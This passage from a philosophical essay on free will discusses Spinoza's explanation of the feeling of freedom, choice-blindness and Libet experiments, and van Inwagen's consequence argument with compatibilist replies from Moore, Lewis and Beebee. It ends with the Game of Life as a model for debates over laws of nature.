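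Real people are never in that last position. Melamed gives the example of raising his right hand. He knows he moved a hand because he wanted an example, but the left would have done as well, and so would moving the right one down. He can't find anything that required this particular movement. The causes people know of narrow their options without reducing them to one, and people experience the gap in their knowledge as an open choice. This happens so often that their belief in free will becomes almost impossible to shake. Then they ask where such desires come from, and answer by inventing a faculty called the will. Spinoza says these are only words, since nobody has any idea what the will is or how it moves the body.

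The step from not knowing a cause to thinking there is none needs more explanation, and Melamed tests it with an objection about a table. In Spinoza's view, all things strive to preserve themselves, and all have minds, however simple. A follower of Spinoza therefore knows that a table strives, but doesn't know most of the causes of its striving. So why doesn't anyone think that tables have free will?

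One reply is that people think the causes of a table's behaviour are obvious, so they see no gap in their knowledge. But if a table suddenly slid across the room, people would suspect a magnet or a transparent wire, and hardly anyone would conclude that the table had decided to move. Another reply is that the belief in free will arises only from introspective awareness of one's own desires. This fails too, because people ascribe free will to others, whose minds they cannot introspect.

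Melamed finds a better answer in part 3 of the *Ethics*, where Spinoza says that people imitate the feelings of things they consider similar to themselves. We readily attribute desires to other human beings, less readily to chimpanzees, and not at all to tables. We never ask whether a table's desires are free because we don't think it has any. This also predicts that if a table fled whenever someone carried a saw into the room, people might start to credit it with a will of its own, as they do with the furniture in animated films.

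The reply explains why people don't attribute desires to tables, but it doesn't fully explain why ignorance has such different effects in the two cases. People who can't explain the table's movement assume that it has a hidden cause, yet Spinoza thinks they assume that a friend's unexplained decision has none. The friend's likeness to them explains why they see a desire in the friend, but they could see the desire and still look for its hidden cause. People often do this when they wonder why someone is acting out of character.

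Even a complete explanation of why people believe something wouldn't show that the belief is false. A child may believe that seven eights are fifty-six only because a teacher made the class repeat it, but the belief is still true. Such an explanation can, however, remove a reason for the belief. If people would feel free whether or not earlier causes determined their choices, then the feeling is no evidence that those causes left the choices open. It isn't evidence of determinism either, because a person whose choices were undetermined would also be unable to find a cause that settled them. So if Spinoza's psychology is right, he has a good answer to Tschirnhaus's appeal to consciousness, but he still needs his other arguments to show that the belief in free will is false.

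Spinoza didn't expect those arguments to remove the feeling of freedom. He compares it to the way the sun still looks about two hundred feet away after we have learned its true distance. The German philosopher J. G. Fichte objected in 1797 that Spinoza could think his philosophy but could never have believed it, because in everyday life he had to regard himself as free. Melamed replies with the case of Benedictus, who has obsessive-compulsive disorder and checks his front door twenty or thirty times whenever he goes out. Benedictus accepts the diagnosis, yet if asked just before the twentieth check whether he could leave the door alone, he says yes. It would be odd for him to reject the diagnosis because he feels able to stop.

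### Experiments on knowing one's own causes

Psychology can help answer whether people are as ignorant of the causes of their actions as Spinoza supposed. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues published *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had picked it. In three of the 15 trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

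Participants noticed the swap at once in only 13% of these trials. Even counting those who said later that they had suspected something, the figure was no more than 26%. In the other trials, participants explained a choice they hadn't made, in much the same way as they explained their real choices. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had picked wore none. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

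The earrings can't have caused the man's choice, so his explanation was wrong, and he seems to have been unaware that he was inventing it. This goes beyond Spinoza's claim that people are ignorant of the causes of their choices, since the people in this experiment thought they knew them. But the experiment doesn't show what caused the original choices. The man may have known why he preferred the first face until the experimenter replaced it.

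Benjamin Libet and his colleagues had described a more famous experiment in their 1983 paper *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity*. Five participants flexed a wrist or fingers whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movements. The signal is too faint to see in a single trial, so the researchers averaged it over 40 movements at a time.

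When participants had not planned the movement, the build-up began about 550 milliseconds before it. They reported feeling the urge about 200 milliseconds before it. Many people inferred that the brain had decided about a third of a second before the person knew.

That inference depends on what the build-up is. Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered another interpretation in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (2012). They supposed that a participant who has agreed to move at some point has a level of activity, x, that drifts up and down and triggers a movement when it reaches a threshold. In each short interval Δt it changes by

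Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here I is a weak, constant push towards moving that comes from the instruction to move sometime soon. The term kx is a leak that pulls the activity down, and ξ is random noise, scaled by c. The push alone isn't enough to reach the threshold, so the exact moment of movement depends on the noise. When researchers line up many movements and average backwards, they include only stretches in which the noise happened to raise the activity. The average therefore rises smoothly from well before the movement, even though no decision to move had occurred when the rise began.

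The model fitted both the brain recordings and the times at which people moved. The team also interrupted waiting participants with clicks at unpredictable times and asked them to respond as fast as possible. The fastest responses tended to follow a drift in the signal that had begun before the click, although participants could not have been preparing for it. If this interpretation is right, the commitment to move may come only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people say they feel the urge.

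Later work has left Libet's result weaker than its reputation. *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) found broadly the same order of events as Libet. But only six studies could be used to estimate the key interval, between the start of the brain activity and the conscious intention, and the estimate was very uncertain. It is also unclear whether wrist movements are a good model for choices. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz and colleagues, 2019), people chose which of two charities would receive a real donation of $1,000. The readiness potential appeared when the choice made no difference to what the charities got, and was absent or much weaker when the choice mattered.

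Neither line of research establishes determinism. Choice blindness concerns how people explain their choices afterwards. Even on Libet's reading, an early readiness potential doesn't show that the movement had to follow, and he thought people could still cancel it in the last tenth of a second or so. Schurger's model contains noise, and the data don't show whether that noise is fundamentally random or has causes too small or numerous to measure. To support determinism, an experiment would have to show that the earlier state of the world allowed only one outcome, and an average over 40 movements can't show that. The experiments do support a more modest part of Spinoza's explanation, that people can be confident but wrong about the origins of their actions.

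### Free and compelled

Spinoza thought that people could gain a kind of freedom without escaping causation. Like Letter 58, Definition 7 of part 1 of the *Ethics* contrasts acting from one's own nature with being compelled by something else. For Spinoza, only God is completely free, because nothing exists outside God that could determine him.

Human beings can meet the standard in part. In the first two definitions of part 3, Spinoza calls a cause adequate if its effect can be clearly understood through it alone, and partial if it can't. A person acts when she is the adequate cause of what happens, and is passive when she is only a partial cause. Someone who works out a proof acts in this sense, because the conclusion follows from ideas she understands. A man who runs from a noise in the dark is passive, because we can't explain his running without the noise and much else that he knows nothing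 about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this freedom as a matter of degree, with people being freer the more they act.

Spinoza thinks nobody becomes wholly free. According to proposition 4 of part 4, human beings are necessarily part of nature, so they always undergo some changes that their own nature doesn't fully explain. Other things are always stronger in the end. Spinoza concludes that people are always subject to passions, by which he means feelings they only partly cause.

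Part 5 gives methods for reducing the power of these passions, and the main one is to understand them. In Proposition 3, Spinoza states that a passion stops being a passion as soon as we form a clear and distinct idea of it. Jealousy shows how this might work. He defines it as a wavering between love and hatred, together with the thought of a rival whom one envies.

Suppose a man believes that his partner has fallen for a colleague. He loves her, hates her for the pain she is causing him, and can't stop thinking about the colleague. He reads her messages and starts quarrels. Any explanation of his behaviour has to mention her late evenings, the colleague's charm and much that he has only imagined, so he is at most a partial cause of it.

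Then he begins to think about the jealousy itself. He separates the feeling from the two people he has attached it to, as Spinoza recommends in proposition 2, and asks what kind of feeling it is. He sees that it comes from loving something changeable that nobody can fully possess, and that anyone who loved in this way could feel it. He also sees that his hatred depended on regarding her as the sole cause of his misery. These thoughts follow from things he understands. As they take up more of his mind, the hatred loses its object and he has less urge to read her messages. He may still ask her what is going on, or even leave. He might have done either out of jealousy, but now he would do it largely because of what he understands.

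For Spinoza, an idea restrains a passion only if the idea is itself a stronger feeling, so the man may understand his jealousy and still go on reading the messages. He may also be unable to understand it adequately, because Spinoza holds that knowing an effect requires knowing its cause, and the causes of his jealousy go back forever. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this objection from Michael Della Rocca, along with Eugene Marshall's reply that people can at least have adequate knowledge of the general features of nature. If Marshall is right, the man can know what jealousy is and how it works without knowing his own complete history. Spinoza himself says only that each of us can understand our feelings in part.

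The process by which the man becomes freer has causes and doesn't begin with an undetermined choice. Perhaps a friend said something, or he read the *Ethics*. When these causes began to affect him, he wasn't yet free in the respect that matters.

### Whether Spinoza was a compatibilist

Freedom, for Spinoza, is acting from the necessity of one's own nature, so it is compatible with determinism and even requires a kind of necessity. It also resembles some recent compatibilist theories. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an influential one, which counts an action as free if it comes from mental processes that are sufficiently sensitive to reasons. The jealous man gains this sensitivity when he stops reacting to every late evening. Kisner, in *Spinoza on Human Freedom*, takes Spinoza to hold that we become free by governing ourselves according to practical principles, which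 sounds like many modern accounts of autonomy.

But compatibilists usually want to show that ordinary adults have free will most of the time, including when they do wrong. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, a compatibilist whom Spinoza had read, counted a person as free if nothing stopped him from doing what he wanted. The talkative drunkard is free by that definition. For Spinoza he isn't, and neither is anyone who acts from hatred or envy. Spinoza thinks desires that arise from reason are always good, so nobody is fully free when doing something bad. His kind of freedom therefore can't be what makes people deserve blame for doing wrong.

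He also agrees with the incompatibilists that a truly free cause would have to be the complete source of its own actions, and he thinks no human being is. The sceptic Galen Strawson has written that not even God could be truly self-determining or ultimately responsible. Melamed comments that Spinoza would agree about responsibility but not about self-determination, since Spinoza's God determines himself completely but deserves no praise for it.

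In Letter 58, Spinoza concedes that people have free will in so far as they aren't acting against their will. A compatibilist like Hobbes asks for little more than this, but Spinoza obviously thinks that it settles nothing, since the drunkard and the infant have it too. If free will means the ability to choose among alternatives, or the control that would make people deserve praise and blame, Spinoza was an incompatibilist who denied that anyone has it. He was a compatibilist only about the freedom that he put in its place. Later compatibilists have mostly argued that a person can be able to do otherwise even if all their choices have determining causes.

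## The judge's raised hand: could a determined agent have done otherwise?

In van Inwagen's *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975), a judge in an imaginary country can spare a condemned criminal by raising his right hand at a set time. The judge considers the case and keeps his hand down, and the criminal dies. To rule out the usual excuses, van Inwagen stipulates that nobody has tied the judge up, drugged him, hypnotised him or put pressure on him, that his arm works, and that he decided only after calm and rational deliberation.

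Most people would say that this judge could have raised his hand. Van Inwagen argues that if determinism is true, he couldn't have.

### The consequence argument

If determinism is true, the state of the world before the judge was born, together with the laws of nature, entails that his hand is down at noon. He has no say over what happened before his birth or what the laws are. So he has no say over what these together entail, including that his hand is down at noon. Philosophers call this the consequence argument.

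The 1975 version concerns what the judge could "render false". Someone who could have reached Chicago by midnight could have rendered false the proposition that he didn't. The phrase lets van Inwagen ask about a person's power over a law in the same terms as his power over his arm. As before, P₀ is a complete description of the world in the remote past, and L states all the laws. If the judge could have raised his hand, he could have rendered false something that P₀ and L jointly entail. He could therefore have rendered P₀ ∧ L false.

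Van Inwagen thinks the judge could have done this only by making L false. He compares the case to the sentence "The Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588, and Peter van Inwagen never visits Alaska". If this sentence is true, he can make it false only if he can visit Alaska, because it is too late to do anything about the Armada.

Van Inwagen also argues that nobody can make a law of nature false. Suppose nothing ever travels faster than light, but Jones, a physicist, has proved that protons would under certain conditions. Jones could create those conditions in a laboratory but decides that the experiment would cost too much. It would then be true that nothing ever travels faster than light, but it wouldn't be a law. Van Inwagen concludes that a proposition isn't a law if anyone could make it false, even by raising a hand.

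Van Inwagen's 1983 book *An Essay on Free Will* contains a more formal version of the argument. In it, NP means that P is true and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether P. Van Inwagen uses two rules.

- Rule alpha: from □P, infer NP. No one has a choice about what is necessarily true.
- Rule beta: from NP and N(P → Q), infer NQ. If no one has a choice about whether a volcano erupts tonight, or about whether the village below will burn if it does, then no one has a choice about whether the village burns.

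Now let P be the truth that the judge's hand is down at noon.

1. □((P₀ ∧ L) → P), from determinism
2. □(P₀ → (L → P)), from 1 by ordinary logic
3. N(P₀ → (L → P)), from 2 by rule alpha
4. NP₀, the premise that the past is fixed
5. N(L → P), from 3 and 4 by rule beta
6. NL, the premise that the laws are fixed
7. NP, from 5 and 6 by rule beta

So neither the judge nor anyone else ever had a choice about whether his hand would be down at noon. The same seven-line argument applies to any other truth about what anyone does.

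Some philosophers distrusted any argument of this kind because people learn to say "he could have done otherwise" by checking for things like ropes and drugs, not for determinism. Van Inwagen replies by inventing a doctrine on which God foresees every act and no foreseen act is free. People don't check for divine foresight either, but nobody would conclude that this doctrine is compatible with free acts.

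### The untossed coin

Van Inwagen found rule beta obviously valid, though he knew of no accepted rule from which to derive it. In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson produced a counterexample. *A Problem for Counterfactual Sufficiency* (Waldrop 2022) presents it with an agent named Sally, who could have tossed a fair coin but didn't. Let p be the truth that the coin does not land heads, and q the truth that it does not land tails. Nobody can make a fair coin land heads at will, so Np is true, and Nq is true for the same reason. But Sally did have a choice about p ∧ q, since tossing the coin would have made it land heads or tails.

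The conditional q → (p ∧ q) means "if the coin doesn't land tails, it lands neither way". It would be false only if the coin landed heads, and nobody could choose heads. So Nq and N(q → (p ∧ q)) are both true. Rule beta then gives N(p ∧ q), which is false, so the rule is invalid.

The judge's case involves nothing like a coin toss, but an argument proves nothing if it relies on an invalid rule. Van Inwagen responded by redefining N. He now calls a truth "untouchable" if no one can do, or ever could have done, anything such that it might be false if they did it. Sally could have tossed the coin, and if she had, it might have landed heads. So neither p nor q was untouchable. This removes the counterexample, but van Inwagen has admitted he is much less confident of the new rule than he once was of the old one.

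Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, supplies the proof that van Inwagen lacked. An untouchable truth is one that would still be true whatever anyone did, within what people are able to do. Suppose that p and "if p then q" are both untouchable. If someone performed an act they are able to perform, both would still be true, and therefore so would q. This holds for every such act, so q is untouchable.

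The proof relies on a standard principle about counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if something were the case. The principle is that if several things would be true on some supposition, whatever follows logically from them would also be true on that supposition. Some logicians reject this for impossible suppositions, but that doesn't matter here because nobody is able to do the impossible.

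The new definition has some strange results. Hausmann imagines Bart, a barber who is shaving himself. Bart counts as able to falsify the proposition that 2 + 2 = 5, because he can shave himself, and when he does, 2 + 2 = 5 is false. This is harmless because the argument applies the definition only to true propositions.

Waldrop objects to a definition that might seem more natural, on which a person can render a truth false only if she can do something such that, if she did it, that truth *would* be false. Suppose Sally had tossed the coin and it had landed heads. On the standard logic, "if she tossed it, it would land heads" would then be true because both parts were true. She would therefore count as having been able to make the coin land heads, but tossing a coin doesn't give anyone that power.

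The "would" reading also makes the counterexample depend on a disputed question about counterfactuals. On Robert Stalnaker's theory, either the coin would have landed heads if Sally had tossed it, or it would not have. If it would have, she could have rendered p false; if not, she could have rendered q false. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) shows that rule beta is valid on this theory.

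Hausmann leaves open whether the premises are true, and the repair makes them harder to defend. It is hard to deny that nobody has a choice about the laws, in the everyday sense of "choice". But the repair adds the claim that nobody is able to do anything such that, if they did it, a law might be false. Compatibilists have argued that a determined judge is able to do such a thing.

### If he had chosen to

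In an older compatibilist reply, G. E. Moore suggested in 1912 that "he could have done it" may mean only "he would have done it if he had chosen to". This is true of the judge, whose arm was healthy, and it may be true even if determinism is. The analysis also separates ordinary abilities from impossible ones. As Beebee (2003) points out in *Local Miracle Compatibilism*, a person who chose to raise her hand would normally raise it, but nobody would run faster than light, however hard she tried.

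Van Inwagen replied in 1975 by rewriting his own premises using Moore's analysis of "could". The premise about the laws becomes the claim that if the judge had chosen to make L false, he would not have succeeded, which still seems true. If all the rewritten premises are true, the consequence argument succeeds on the compatibilist's own account of "could". If one of them is false, van Inwagen treats it as a counterexample to that account, because he has argued separately for each original premise. A compatibilist who finds Moore's analysis more certain than those premises could instead conclude that the original premise is false. But the analysis has counterexamples that don't involve determinism.

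J. L. Austin described a golfer who misses a very short putt and is annoyed because he could have holed it. He tried, in exactly those conditions, and missed. So it seems that people can be able to do something and still fail when they try. Keith Lehrer gave an example of the opposite problem in 1968. A man with a pathological horror of blood is offered a bowl of small red sweets, which look to him like drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose one, so he can't take one.

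Incompatibilists say that a determined judge is like the man with the sweets. The judge's hand would have gone up if he had chosen to raise it, but the past and the laws ruled out that choice. Adding that he would have made that choice if he had chosen to make it only raises the same question about the earlier choice.

More recent compatibilists known as the "new dispositionalists", including Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara, have replaced Moore's conditional with a theory of dispositions (Sekatskaya and Schurz 2021). A disposition is a tendency to respond to a certain stimulus in a certain way. A fragile glass, for example, tends to break when struck, and it is still fragile when packed in foam that keeps it from breaking. According to the dispositionalists, the ability to raise one's hand is a disposition to raise it when one tries. Austin's golfer is disposed to hole short putts, even though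 he occasionally misses one. Lehrer's man seems to lack a different disposition, the disposition to choose a red sweet when he has good reason to.

Determinism doesn't threaten dispositions. A glass that will sit on a shelf until it melts in a fire is fragile now, even if its whole future was settled long ago. So the theory gives a good account of what the judge has and a paralysed man lacks. But an incompatibilist will reply that a fragile glass packed in foam can't, in one plain sense, break while the foam is round it. In the same way, the past and the laws may leave the judge's disposition intact but prevent him from using it.

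A dispositionalist can answer that the foam is an obstacle, because it would stop the glass from breaking if someone dropped it, whereas nothing would have stopped the judge's hand if he had tried to raise it. I think that is right about the hand, but it does not answer the incompatibilist's question of whether he could have tried.

### A law broken just beforehand

David Lewis offered no analysis of "could" in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981). He argued instead that the consequence argument runs together two claims about the judge:

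- He is able to do something such that, if he did it, an event contrary to the actual laws would have occurred.
- He is able to break a law. That is, he is able to do something such that, if he did it, his act would be contrary to the actual laws, or would cause an event that was.

Lewis thought that a compatibilist has to accept only the weaker claim, and that it isn't absurd. He relied on his own theory of counterfactuals, which uses possible worlds, or complete ways things might have been. Among the worlds where the judge raises his hand, those most like the actual world determine what would have happened if he had raised it.

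1. P₀ and L entail that the judge's hand is down at noon. So a world where it is up must differ from ours in its past or its laws.
2. Suppose the laws are the same. Then the two worlds can't match at any earlier moment, because deterministic laws would lead from a shared moment to the same noon. Lewis regards the loss of all that shared history as a large difference.
3. Suppose the histories match right up to noon, and the hand then flies up although no signal has reached the muscles. This world shares more of our history, but it contains a conspicuous breach of our laws.
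4. Suppose the histories match until just before noon, when a few extra neurons fire in the judge's brain. He decides on mercy, and from then on everything follows our laws, including the movement of his arm. This world needs only a tiny breach, so it is the closest.
5. Therefore, if the judge had raised his hand, a small event contrary to our laws would have occurred just beforehand.

Lewis called such an event a divergence miracle. It is a miracle only by the standard of our laws. L is false in the world where the event happens, so L doesn't state that world's laws, and the event breaks none of them.

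Lewis's ranking puts avoiding large and widespread breaches first, preserving as much exact shared history as possible second, and avoiding small breaches third. Beebee illustrates this with someone who spends the next half hour at her desk, and considers how she would have got to the pub if she had been there in ten minutes' time. She might have sat still until the last tenth of a second, vanished, and reappeared in the pub doorway. Or a few neurons might have fired after five minutes and made her want a beer, so that she walked there. If she vanishes, the world matches ours for nearly five minutes longer, but vast numbers of molecules have to disappear and reassemble. Avoiding such a large breach takes priority over the longer match, so it is more accurate to say that she would have walked.

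In the judge's case, the miracle happens first and leads to the movement of his hand. The raised hand doesn't cause the miracle, and it isn't contrary to any law of nature, since judges raise their hands every day without violating one. So Lewis can accept that the judge was able to raise his hand without accepting that he was able to break a law of nature.

Lewis's answer depends on what "render false" means. If a person can render a law false just by being able to do something such that the law would have been false, then the judge could have rendered L false, and the premise that no one can do so is mistaken. If the act itself has to conflict with the law, or cause something that does, then the judge couldn't have rendered L false, but the comparison with Alaska fails. A visit to Alaska would falsify one half of van Inwagen's sentence on its own, whereas a raised hand conflicts only with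 P₀ and L together. The judge could have done something inconsistent with the pair without being able to do anything inconsistent with either one alone.

### A different past

Other compatibilists say that the judge was able to raise his hand, and that if he had, the laws would have been the same but the past would have been different. *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) lists John Perry and Cian Dorr among them. They don't claim that he could have changed the past after it had happened.

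Graham (2017), reviewing van Inwagen's *Thinking about Free Will*, imagines Alice sitting in front of a button that she has no desire to press. She doesn't press it, but says that of course she was able to. If she had pressed it, she would have wanted to just beforehand, because otherwise she wouldn't have pressed it. So Alice was able to press the button, and if she had, the recent past would have been slightly different. People sometimes reason this way, and the story doesn't depend on whether determinism is true.

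Van Inwagen would deny that Alice was able to press the button. He has argued that people are rarely able to do otherwise, and that someone with no desire at all to do something isn't able to do it. Graham finds it more plausible that people can have an ability they have no desire to use, and most people would probably agree with him.

Alice's case supports a difference of only a few moments, and Lewis accepts that much, since his small miracle also happens before the act. If the laws are deterministic and stay the same, the past has to differ at every moment, though the differences may be very small. Two shots on the billiard table with the rounded obstacle can start at almost the same angle and finish far apart. Similarly, two histories might differ for billions of years only in ways too small to notice, with the Armada losing in both, and then lead two judges to different decisions shortly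 before noon. But P₀ is a complete description, so even a microscopic difference makes it false, and anyone who takes this view has to reject the premise NP₀.

Van Inwagen (2025), in *Ginet's Principle*, defends that premise with the philosopher Carl Ginet's slogan that "our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past." He gives the actual past a proper name, Clio. Suppose Ingrid is able to do something such that, if she did it, the past might have been different. Then she is able to do something after which she might truly say, "Clio is not the actual past." Van Inwagen thinks nobody could have such an ability, though he adds that people who disagree aren't denying the obvious. Ingrid's kind of compatibilist already believes that another past would have been the actual one all along, and her sentence means no more than that, though it sounds as if she had replaced one past with another.

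Ginet's principle, combined with a similar principle about the laws, gives a short proof. Suppose that if someone did something they are able to do, any world that might then be actual would have our laws and match ours at one or more moments. If determinism is true, only the actual world meets both conditions, so nobody is able to do anything except what they actually do.

### The power to work miracles

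Van Inwagen admires Lewis's paper but thinks its reply credits ordinary people with miraculous powers. In *Freedom to Break the Laws* (2004), he defined a miracle as an event that would be inconsistent with the laws together with the whole truth about the past. Suppose the prophet Elijah is in Jerusalem and will be in Babylon ten minutes from now. Being in Babylon would not by itself break any law, but given where he is now, his arrival would be a miracle. If determinism is true, the judge's raised hand would also be a miracle by this definition, so anyone who says he could have raised it is saying he could have worked a miracle.

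Kuźniar (2023), in *Are we free to work miracles?*, objects that the definition of a miracle is too broad. Suppose Jesus rose from the dead contrary to the laws of nature, and that this is why people decorate eggs at Easter. The past then contains an event that the laws and the earlier past rule out, so everything after it is inconsistent with the past and the laws, and every painted egg counts as a miracle. Christians don't consider the eggs miracles, even if they think nobody would paint them without the resurrection. The judge's raised hand is like the painted egg, because in Lewis's story it follows lawfully from an earlier event that was contrary to our laws.

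Graham defends Lewis by distinguishing two ways of making something happen. A person can cause the event, as in breaking a window, or perform an action that is itself the event, as in raising an arm. The judge would not make the divergence miracle happen in either way. Graham thinks we are confident that people can't make miracles happen, but have no firm intuitions about whether they can do something that a miracle would have preceded. Neal Tognazzini has also replied to van Inwagen on Lewis's behalf.

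Beebee's 2003 paper attacks the assumption, shared by both defences, that the miracle would not be the agent's own act. She imagines herself at a house auction, where she has to decide quickly whether to raise her hand to make a higher bid, and decides not to. Lewis would say that she was able to bid, and that if she had, a small miracle would have come first. But perhaps the smallest change that would have made her hand go up was her deciding to raise it. In that case, the decision would have been the miracle. Deciding is something she does, so if she was able to decide to bid, she was able to perform an act contrary to the laws.

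Lewis can't reply that some earlier miracle must have led to the decision, because the same reasoning would require another miracle before that one, and so on without end. He might reply that the change could have happened in many equally small ways, so that no particular event would definitely have been the miracle. But he conceded that in some possible worlds, where events proceed in discrete steps, one possible change would clearly be the smallest. Beebee concludes that Lewis has no basis for saying that nobody in a deterministic world can break a law.

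She traces the difficulty to what Lewis's argument requires of the laws. If they are only patterns in what happens, as Lewis believed, it is easy to see why the judge could do something that would require a different pattern, but hard to see why he couldn't break the pattern himself. If the laws constrain what happens, he can't do either. On both views, the laws apply to decisions in the same way as to other events.

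I think Beebee's argument succeeds against Lewis's claim that nobody is able to break a law. It is less effective against his claim that the judge could have raised his hand. She describes a power to decide differently, with a few neurons firing contrary to the actual laws, and a compatibilist could accept that people have this power. Beebee says that compatibilists who want to keep the ability to do otherwise must accept and defend this consequence. The alternative is to agree that determined agents can't do otherwise, but deny that responsibility requires it. In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee rejects van Inwagen's claim that a free agent in a deterministic world must be able to work miracles. She still thinks Lewis can't rule out such abilities without a broadly conditional account of ability.

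In *Ginet's Principle*, van Inwagen restates his point without the word "miracle". Suppose earlier events and the laws have settled by five o'clock that Tim will drink his third martini at 7:07. The next day Sophie, who believes in both determinism and free will, tells him that he ought to have stopped at two. She has to believe that Tim was able to do something he would have done only if a causally impossible event had happened first. Critics often accuse libertarians of believing in freedom from causal laws, but van Inwagen says the accusation fits Sophie better, since libertarians think everything people do is consistent with the past and the laws.

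He adds a case about promising. You are a determinist who believes in free will, and you are sure that next week you will answer "Yes" to an important question. A friend whose life depends on the answer begs you to promise to say "No". You want to refuse because you couldn't keep the promise, but by your own philosophy you may be able to say "No". Van Inwagen isn't sure what you should tell your friend. One possible answer is that an honest promise requires both the ability to keep it and some confidence that you will. Someone who knows that she never gets up at five shouldn't promise to, even if she could. That explains the refusal, though your friend may still feel that you could at least try.

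Van Inwagen advises compatibilists to accept the odd-sounding ability and argue that it is harmless. The impossible events could be as slight as David Hume's example of a feather that rises when the wind is just too weak to lift it, rather than as dramatic as turning water into wine. They also never happen, because if Tim was going to have a third martini, he was never going to use his ability to stop at two. A pane of glass may be similar, since it would break if a brick hit it even if the past and the laws entail that it never will break. Van Inwagen describes himself as setting out what compatibilists must accept, and doesn't claim to have refuted compatibilism.

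I think Lewis's reply shows that the consequence argument doesn't prove incompatibilism. A person can have the ability Lewis describes without being able to affect the laws in any ordinary sense. But Lewis doesn't show that the judge has this ability. He assumes the judge could have raised his hand and works out what else would then have been true. Fischer, in *Freedom and Miracles*, judges the incompatibilist's argument incomplete, but he also thinks compatibilists who reject it have to rely on a fine distinction that is hard to justify.

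### What Spinoza's ban on miracles leaves open

Spinoza denied that anything ever happens contrary to the laws of nature. The judge's story contains no such event, because his hand stays down. Lewis credits the judge only with an ability that he didn't use, and also thinks that no possible world contains an event contrary to its own laws. A reader could therefore agree with Spinoza about Gibeon and with Lewis about the judge.

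Determinism rules out a raised hand if the past and the laws both stay exactly as they are, and nobody in this dispute claims otherwise. Lewis's reply depends on there being a possible world in which a few extra neurons fire contrary to our actual laws. If Spinoza was also right that the laws could not have been different, no such world is possible and the reply fails.

Spinoza also recognised laws of psychology, but van Inwagen's 1975 argument excludes those about the voluntary behaviour of rational agents, such as a law that children who never learn to be ashamed of lying will lie whenever it suits them. Van Inwagen allowed that free will might be compatible with determinism based on such laws. Spinoza would not have welcomed this exception, but his account of bodily movement didn't depend on psychological laws. He thought physical causes alone were enough to explain every movement of the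 body, including the raising of the judge's arm.

If Spinoza was also a necessitarian, then on his view the judge's hand was necessarily down. Rule alpha then gives NP in a single step, without rule beta or any premise about the past or the laws. Moore's analysis would not help the judge, because on Lewis's logic a counterfactual that supposes an impossible event is trivially true. Both "If the judge had chosen to raise his hand, he would have raised it" and "If the judge had chosen to raise his hand, he would have flown to the moon" would be true.

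## A grid of live and dead cells: do laws govern, and can choice exist at a higher level?

One premise of van Inwagen's argument about the judge is that nobody has any choice about the laws of nature. Whether this is true may depend on what a law is. Nobody knows all the laws of the actual world, so it helps to begin with a much smaller, deterministic world, the Game of Life, which the English mathematician John Conway invented in 1970.

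The game takes place on an endless grid of square cells. Each cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. Time passes in steps, and at each step all the cells change together according to one rule:

- A live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live. Otherwise it dies.
- A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live. Otherwise it stays dead.

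Suppose three cells in a horizontal row are live and all the others are dead.

```
. . . . .      . . . . .      . . . . .
. . . . .      . . # . .      . . . . .
. # # # .      . . # . .      . # # # .
. . . . .      . . # . .      . . . . .
. . . . .      . . . . .      . . . . .
  start          step 1         step 2
```

The middle cell has two live neighbours, so it survives. Each end cell has only one, so it dies. The dead cells just above and below the middle touch all three live cells, so they come to life. No other dead cell touches more than two. The result is a vertical row. At the second step the same thing happens at right angles, which brings back the horizontal row. The pattern alternates between the two rows for ever.

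Anyone who knows the rule and the pattern at one step can work out every later step, but not always the earlier ones. For example, an empty grid may always have been empty, or it may have held a single live cell that has just died. So the Game of Life is deterministic only towards the future, which is the direction that matters to people worried about free will.

### Rules that produce and rules that summarise

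When a computer runs the game, the rule comes first. The program contains the rule, and the computer applies it to each state to produce the next.

Suppose a reader finds a thick flip book with a grid drawn on every page. Nobody knows who drew it or how. The reader notices that each page follows from the one before by Conway's rule. The rule is true of the book, but it may be just a short description of the pages and not what produced them.

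Philosophers disagree in much the same way about the laws of nature. On a governing view, laws make events happen as they do, or at least prevent them from happening otherwise. David Armstrong, for example, held that a law is a relation of necessitation between properties. In the grid, being dead with three live neighbours would necessitate being live one step later. Armstrong thought these relations could have been different, but that events must conform to the ones that hold.

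The rival view is called Humean because David Hume doubted that anyone ever observes a necessary connection between events. Humeans think the world is one event after another, and laws are regularities among those events. But some regularities are not laws. For example, it may be that no live cell in the flip book is ever more than fifty squares from the centre, but that could be just an accident of how the first page was drawn.

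The usual Humean solution is the "best system" account, which comes from John Stuart Mill, Frank Ramsey and David Lewis. On this account, the laws are the generalisations that belong to whichever true systems of the facts best combine simplicity with strength, meaning how informative they are. A complete list of the cells on every page leaves nothing out, but it is as long as the book. "Most cells are dead" is short but gives very little information. Conway's rule takes two lines and, given the first page, yields all the others.

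In the actual world, the facts that the laws summarise include everything people ever do. Future events count as much as past ones, so on this view the laws depend partly on what people have yet to decide.

### Fred's breakfast

Beebee and Mele (2002), in *Humean Compatibilism*, use this feature of the best system account against the consequence argument. They imagine a cosmic scribe, Sam, who records everything that happens, and a pattern expert, Pat, who studies the record after the world has ended. Pat finds that the early part of the record, together with a few of the regularities in it, entails the rest. She concludes that those regularities were the laws and that the world was deterministic. Then she wonders whether anyone could have done otherwise.

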